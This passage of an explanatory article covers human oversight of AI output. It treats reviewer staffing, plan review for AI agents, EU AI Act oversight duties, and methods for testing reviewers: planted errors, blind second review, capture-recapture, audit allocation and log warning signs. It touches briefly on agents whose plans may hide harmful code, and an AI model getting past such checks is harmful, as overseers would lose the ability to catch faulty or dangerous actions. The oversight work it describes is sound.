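| Seven reviewers check everything | 400 | 6.3 | 5.0% | 16 |
| Software approves 220, three reviewers check the rest | 180 | 6.0 | 8.9% | 12.8 |
| Software blocks 10 faulty outputs, three reviewers check the rest | 390 | 2.8 | 2.6% | 16 |

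Hiring is the simplest solution, but it costs four more salaries, and the new reviewers still have to check the output carefully. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why getting reviewers to do so becomes expensive as AI improves. As a simplified example, suppose a careful check takes $1 worth of the reviewer's effort, and the employer discovers a skipped check only when a faulty output gets through. To make checking worthwhile, the penalty for a discovered skip must be at least $20 if one output in 20 is faulty, and at least $1,000 if one in 1,000 is. Few employers could impose a $1,000 penalty, so most would have to pay for careful checking in some other way.

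Sending fewer outputs to reviewers works only if the selection is good. In the third row, the software wrongly approves four faulty outputs without human review. Reviewers spend a full six minutes on each of the other 180 and catch 12.8 faults, hardly more than the 12 they would catch by rushing through everything. To catch at least 12, they need a group that contains at least 15 of the 20 faults, or 75%. If the software chose at random, the group would contain only nine faults and reviewers would catch about seven.

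Bastani and Cachon recommend AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look. But according to the magazine, modern AI tools tend to fail rarely and unpredictably. That makes it hard to select the right outputs for review, so an organisation should test its selection method on outputs with known faults before it stops reviewing the rest.

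Software that blocks faulty outputs barely reduces the reviewers' workload. In the last row, it removes half of the faults but still leaves 390 outputs to check, so the reviewers are as rushed as before. The remaining faults are rarer, which makes people more likely to miss them, and probably subtler, since software tends to stop the obvious ones. If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, software and reviewers together would catch 14 faults instead of 16. They would catch fewer than reviewers working without the software only if the reviewers' catch rate fell below 20%. This calculation leaves out the sound outputs that real software would wrongly block, which someone would have to recover or produce again.

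For AI agents, people can review a whole plan instead of each step. If the 400 outputs are steps in plans of 16 steps each, there are 25 plans, and three reviewers sharing them could spend 43 minutes on each plan. If 5% of steps are faulty, independently of one another, 56% of plans would contain at least one fault, which is often enough to keep reviewers interested.

However, a plan only shows what the agent intends to do. It may not reveal that a file contains harmful code or that the agent will change course after an error, so someone or something still has to check risky actions when they happen. A single careless approval also lets through 16 steps instead of one. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single prompts, but they may not be reviewing them more carefully. Plan review doesn't help when the 400 outputs are unrelated, such as letters to different customers.

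According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is unfit for use until its developers have fixed it. Managers may prefer not to suspend a system while this happens. In the example, halving the number of faulty outputs at the source would prevent ten faults a day without the false alarms that blocking software produces, though the reviewers would face the same problem with rarer faults.

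### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and policing. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

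Article 14 sets no limit on reviewers' working hours, the number of items they review or the time for each. It specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Applying that rule to all 400 outputs in the staffing example would double the review time to 80 hours a day.

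The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't specify this, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. Organisations must also follow the provider's instructions, which can include oversight measures, so a provider could set a maximum number of reviews per hour.

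Providers have little reason to make their product more expensive to use in this way, and they don't control the customer's queue. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Staffing and workload are part of that context.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards might give more detail about oversight, but only one of the standards for high-risk systems had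 appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

The EU's Working Time Directive covers reviewers as it does other employees. It caps the average week at 48 hours and restricts night shifts and the time between breaks, but it does not limit how many items a reviewer judges in an hour. People who check AI output under the AI Act have no task-specific limits like those for airport screeners and American slide readers.

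The EDPS checklist includes questions about whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, whether they are free of other tasks while reviewing, and whether they get "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. It is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and doesn't specify a maximum workload, so each institution would have to calculate one from the time a proper review takes.

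## Sampling and auditing human review of AI output

An organisation can't assume that findings about mammograms or airport baggage apply to its own reviewers, so it has to test them.

### Comparing early and late reviews

A simple test compares the first two hours of each shift with the last two. The software that distributes outputs to reviewers takes those that can wait until the end of the day and randomly assigns each to an early or a late slot. It does the same with a small number of planted errors. Reviewers must not be able to skip or postpone items.

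If the outputs are too urgent to hold back, the software can randomise the timing of the planted errors only. Those errors will be equally hard to catch early and late, but the queue may be longer late in the day, so a fall in the catch rate could come from workload instead of tiredness.

Each planted error should go to some reviewers early and to others late, so that neither slot gets the harder errors. The software records the hour, the time since the reviewer's last break, the number of items already seen that shift, the decision and how long it took for every item. The test needs overlapping shifts, like those of the Swedish nurses, to separate time of day from time on task. Somebody also has to check what reviewers flagged in each slot, so that the test measures false alarms as well as caught errors.

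The manager should write down the analysis before the test begins, including the number of planted errors, the main comparison and the reasons for leaving out a session. The main comparison should be between each reviewer's early and late catch rates. When the test stops also matters, because if a manager checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of finding a difference that isn't real rises from 5% to about 14%.

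### How many planted errors the test needs

The number depends mostly on the size of the decline the organisation wants to detect. If p₁ is the early catch rate, p₂ the late one and p̄ their average, the number of planted errors needed in each slot is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.8416 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real decline of the chosen size.

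The table applies the formula to the decline that Anthropic reported among its testers and to two smaller declines. The last column assumes a team of three in which each reviewer gets one planted error early and one late in the day, every day.

| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors per slot | Working days for three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | 106 | 36 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 98 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 | 365 |

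Detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many planted errors, because the difference is squared in the formula. A team of three would need almost a year and a half to detect a five-point decline, and by then the AI system and some of the reviewers would probably have changed. To finish in a month, the team would need 104 planted errors a day. In the staffing example, three reviewers can properly check only 180 outputs a day, so more than half of the outputs they checked would be planted.

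A small test that finds no significant decline is weak evidence that there isn't one. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors early and 78 of 100 late, the measured fall is two percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 13-point fall to a 9-point rise.

The formula also treats every result as independent, which is optimistic because reviewers all tend to miss the same difficult planted errors. Showing ten errors a hundred times each therefore reveals less than showing a thousand different ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, allowed for this by grouping the results by planted error. Reviewers may also differ in how much they tire, and more data from the same three people can't show how the next person hired will perform. However, comparing each reviewer with themselves removes differences in general skill, which can make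 the test more precise.

Small teams can pool their results over several months or with other teams that do the same work. They can also look only for large declines, which is often reasonable. If there are ten faulty outputs in each half of the day, and reviewers catch 80% of them in the first half and 75% in the second, they miss an average of one extra fault every two days. Unless those faults are serious, that difference probably wouldn't justify a new rota.

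### What planted errors should look like

Planted errors measure performance only on the kinds of fault the organisation thinks to plant. *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 study of AI reviewers, gives examples for financial summaries: a figure from the wrong period, another company's figure or transposed digits. A language model could plausibly make these errors, whereas a random number in the middle of a sentence would be too easy to spot.

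Omissions are easy to forget when planting errors to test reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information from the papers. Human reviewers may not have the same weakness, but a test without omissions could not reveal it.

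Real faults that were found after release, for instance through customer complaints, make good planted errors because a reviewer has already missed them once. A set of only faults that reviewers caught would be too easy.

Reviewers should also believe that the AI system produced the planted errors. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they thought an AI had made it than when they thought a person had. A test that presents the errors as a colleague's work could therefore overstate how well people check AI output.

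### How planted errors change the work

The airport software that projects fictional threats onto bags shows that planting errors regularly is practical, but planting too many changes how reviewers behave. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured this effect among specialist radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one laboratory session.

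| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work. They knew the session was a study, so the prevalence of cancer may not explain the whole difference. But an organisation that tested its reviewers in a special session full of faults would probably also overestimate how many faults they catch in normal work.

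Planting errors raises the share of faulty outputs proportionally more when real faults are rare. If the three reviewers check 180 outputs a day and six are planted errors, the faulty share rises from 5% to about 8%. If only one real output in 1,000 is faulty, the same six errors raise it from 0.1% to 3.4%. Keeping the share realistic then requires planting fewer errors a day, so the test takes longer.

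Feedback on planted errors can also shift reviewers' thresholds for flagging an error. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned after each of these whether they had been right. The other images stood for the real work, and 20% of them always showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work but raised more false alarms.

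An organisation could use this effect if missing a fault is much worse than raising a needless flag, but doing so is unlikely to make reviewers better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) raised prevalence from 4% to 44% by adding artificial targets to a simulated screening task. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people caught more real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The participants were not radiologists, and the researchers compared one person who saw extra targets with a pair who did not.

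Planted errors of the wrong kind may not make reviewers more willing to flag errors. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which adding a common tool helped people find a rare tool, but adding water bottles to 44% of images did not help them find guns. By the same logic, planted spelling mistakes might do little to keep a reviewer alert to wrong drug doses.

These results suggest testing reviewers separately from training them. During a test, planted errors should be rare, and the organisation should wait until the end to give reviewers feedback, including what they missed.

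### Preventing harm and keeping reviewers' trust

The worst outcome is that a reviewer approves a planted error and it reaches a customer or patient. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted cases fictitious names and numbers and blocked any official report on them. Anthropic changed only the text of the permission prompt, so approving the prompt could not run the dangerous command. For a document, the software can show the reviewer an altered copy and release the original. Someone must transfer any corrections of real errors from the copy to the original, and keep the copy out of the data used to retrain the AI system.

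When the AI's output takes effect immediately or people outside the team can see it, this separation may be impossible. The EDPS checklist recommends regular "anomaly injections" only where they do not harm individuals or the reviewers' performance. If an organisation can't meet that condition, it can inject the anomalies into a separate copy of the system, though reviewers may behave differently there.

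Secret tests can also damage trust, but reviewers can know that errors will be planted without knowing when. The radiologists in Evans's study had all agreed to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case, so consent need not spoil the measurement. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney advises sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Anonymity makes sense for small tests, because one person could easily miss a few errors by bad luck.

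The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests "mystery shopping" in *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information, to test whether they stick to a correct objection. A planted error alone doesn't test this. But reviewers who have been misled this way may start to doubt genuine information too, so the exercise should be rare, and someone should explain it to them afterwards.

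### Blind second review

A second reviewer can find faults that nobody planted. The second review must be blind, so the reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided. Otherwise the second reviewer may copy that decision, and their agreement won't be evidence of accuracy. The second review should also happen at a random time, so that tired reviewers don't always check the work of other tired reviewers. The random timing is meant to make the measurement fair, not to catch more errors, since reading mammograms in reversed order did not noticeably improve detection.

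Two blind reviews make it possible to estimate how many faults both people missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch carry marks. If most do, the first catch must have included most of the population. According to El-Emam and Laitenberger's *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999), researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply the idea to software inspection.

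For example, one reviewer finds 30 real faults in a batch and the other finds 24, of which 18 are the same. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second one's 24 faults, or 75%. If the first reviewer caught 75% of all the faults, the total must be 30 / 0.75, or 40. In general,

estimated total = faults found by the first × faults found by the second / faults found by both

| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed |
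|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 18 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

The reviewers found 36 different faults between them, so about four remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives a total of 39.8 here, and it still works when the reviewers find no faults in common. Someone must first remove false alarms from both lists, because a false alarm raised by only one reviewer would increase the estimated total.

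### Why the estimate is usually too low

The calculation assumes that a fault missed by one reviewer is no harder than average for the other to find. Reviewers usually miss the same difficult faults, so the calculation tends to underestimate the total. In an extreme case, the batch contains another 20 faults that neither reviewer can see, which brings the true total to 60. The estimate is still 40, because the reviewers still find 30 and 24 faults, with 18 in common.

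Faults that are merely difficult cause the same problem. For example, a batch might have 30 easy faults that each reviewer catches 90% of the time and 30 hard ones that each catches 30% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 27 easy faults and 9 hard ones, 36 in all. The two reviewers have about 27 faults in common, 24.3 easy and 2.7 hard. The estimated total is then 36 × 36 / 27, which is 48 instead of 60, and each reviewer's catch rate appears to be 75% when it is really 60%.

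El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated thousands of inspections of documents with 30 faults. In one set of simulations, two inspectors each caught 45% of easy faults and 5% of hard ones. Chapman's estimate of the total number of faults was typically 3% too low when all the faults were easy, 33% too low when a third were hard, and 57% too low when two-thirds were hard.

Tests with real inspectors gave similar results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested capture-recapture methods on data from NASA software professionals who inspected documents with known faults. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough to be useful, and most estimates were too low. Few organisations will pay for four blind reviews of every output, but they could pay for four reviews of each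 output in a small sample.

The estimate of remaining faults from two reviewers is best treated as a minimum. If it is high, the batch needs another review, but even if it is low, there may still be many faults that both reviewers find hard to see. Planted errors can reveal some of these, provided that some of the planted errors are also hard to see.

Capture-recapture can also hide part of a decline during the day. Suppose the first reviewer in the example with 60 faults gets tired and catches only 10% of the hard faults instead of 30%, but still catches 90% of the easy ones. The true catch rate falls from 60% to 50%, but the rate measured against the faults a fresh second reviewer finds falls only from 75% to 70%, because most of those faults are easy ones.

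Adding reviewers doesn't always fix a weakness they share. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people searched for cancerous cells that made up 10% of the images. Individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Checking an item more closely whenever any one reviewer flags it would avoid this problem but would cause more false alarms.

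### Whether to audit late work more heavily

An audit is a check of outputs that have already passed review. If reviewers catch fewer faults late in the day, it seems natural to audit the late work more. How much more depends on whether the organisation wants to estimate how many faults reviewers miss or to find as many of those faults as possible.

Consider a company that reviews 5,000 outputs in the first half of each day and 5,000 in the second. In each half, 2% are faulty, or 100 outputs. Reviewers catch 80% of the faults early and 70% late, so 20 faults escape early and 30 escape late. The overall escape rate is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. (Reviewers flag so few outputs that the calculation can ignore the difference between all outputs and approved ones.)

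To estimate the escape rate as precisely as possible, the company can follow a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the rule: sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. For outputs that are either faulty or sound, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the escape rate. The two halves of the day are the same size, so the late share of the audit should be

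√(0.006 × 0.994) / (√(0.006 × 0.994) + √(0.004 × 0.996)) ≈ 55%

Reviewers let through 50% more faults in late work than in early work, but late work should get only about 22% more audits. Even if they let through nine times as many, late work's share of the audits would rise only to about 75%. The table compares three ways of auditing 1,000 outputs a day, assuming that the auditor recognises every fault.

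| Audits, early and late | Faults found per day | Margin of error for the escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 5.0 | ±0.41 points |
| 450 and 550 | 5.1 | ±0.41 points |
| 0 and 1,000 | 6.0 | no overall estimate |

Neyman's allocation is hardly better than an equal split, which is simpler and doesn't depend on knowing the escape rates in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) deals with unknown rates by checking a small pilot sample from each group, usually ten items, and using the results to allocate the remaining checks. That can work when accuracy differs a lot between groups, but here, about 90% of the time, neither pilot would find a fault.

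One day's audit gives only a rough estimate of the escape rate under any of these plans, because a margin of 0.41 points is almost as large as the rate. Over 21 working days, the margin shrinks to about 0.09 points. The EDPS checklist gives the example of auditing 10% of decision logs, which is also the share in the company's audit, but precision depends much more on the number of outputs checked than on the percentage.

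### Audits that look for faults

Auditing only late work finds the most faults in the table, but just one more per day than an equal split. Time of day is a weak guide to where faults are, because 99.4% of the late outputs are sound too. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) provides a formula that shows how much a better guide would help:

escape rate among unaudited outputs = original escape rate × (1 − share of escaped faults found) / (1 − share of outputs audited)

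A random audit of 10% of outputs finds about 10% of the escaped faults and leaves the escaped-fault rate among the unaudited outputs at 0.5%. Auditing 1,000 late outputs instead finds 12% of the escaped faults and lowers that rate only to 0.49%. If a risk score could pick out the 10% of outputs that contain 40% of the escaped faults, auditing those would lower the rate to 0.33%. Such a score might use the type of task, the AI system's own uncertainty or disagreement between two systems.

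A company can't estimate its overall escape rate directly from a targeted audit, because the auditor looked where faults were most likely. To estimate that rate and still target likely faults, it could use half of its audits on a random sample and half on the riskiest outputs. Auditors get tired too, so the company should vary the time of day at which they check work that was reviewed early or late in the day.

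An audit of approved outputs is a poor way to find out whether reviewers got worse, because the number of missed faults also depends on how many the AI system made. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 outputs early in the day and 5,000 late, and miss 20 faults early and 30 late. If 2% of outputs were faulty in both periods, reviewers caught 80% of the faults early and 70% late. But they could also have caught 80% in both periods, if 3% of the late outputs were faulty. Auditing more outputs wouldn't separate these explanations unless the auditor also counted the faults that reviewers had caught.

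Auditing also requires far more checking than planting errors does. To detect a rise in the escape rate from 0.4% to 0.6% with 80% power, the company would have to audit about 19,500 outputs from each half of the day. It could detect the same decline in reviewing, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, with 294 planted errors in each half. The mandatory rescreening of cervical slides has the same weakness as auditing, since most rechecked slides are normal.

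### Warning signs in review logs

Review logs take less work to collect than audits or planted errors because the software already records them. The EDPS checklist recommends measuring reviewers' reaction times and how often they override the AI or disagree with each other. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to look more closely.

Approval times are most informative when compared with the length of the output. At 240 words a minute, reading 1,200 words takes five minutes, so a reviewer who approves such a document in ten seconds hasn't read it all. Uniform times are also suspicious when the outputs vary in length. A reviewer who spends about 40 seconds on every document, whether it has 100 words or 2,000, probably isn't reading the long ones fully.

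But review times may be uniform because the outputs are similar or because the reviewer has to check the same two fields in each one. Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse either. The English mammogram readers sped up with no significant change in their catch rate. Longer times can be just as misleading, because a reviewer may leave a document open while answering email. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can wait before clicking. Even people who keep looking may not find more. Chen and Howe cite research in which forcing people to search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult task.

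Override rates have the same limitation as approval rates, because they depend on the quality of the outputs as well as on the reviewer. The ICO recommends recording the reason for each override, which helps an auditor tell justified overrides from needless ones.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for testing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Coney suggests asking reviewers how confident they are and comparing their answers with their accuracy. This could identify people who don't realise how much they miss, but it still requires outputs with known answers.

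Log data are therefore more useful for choosing whose work to check than for judging it. If one reviewer's approval times suddenly become short and uniform after 4 p.m., a manager can audit a random sample of that person's recent late-day approvals and compare it with a sample of their morning approvals. The ICO guidance also calls for a way to review decisions again and overturn them, for instance when one reviewer's work proves unreliable.
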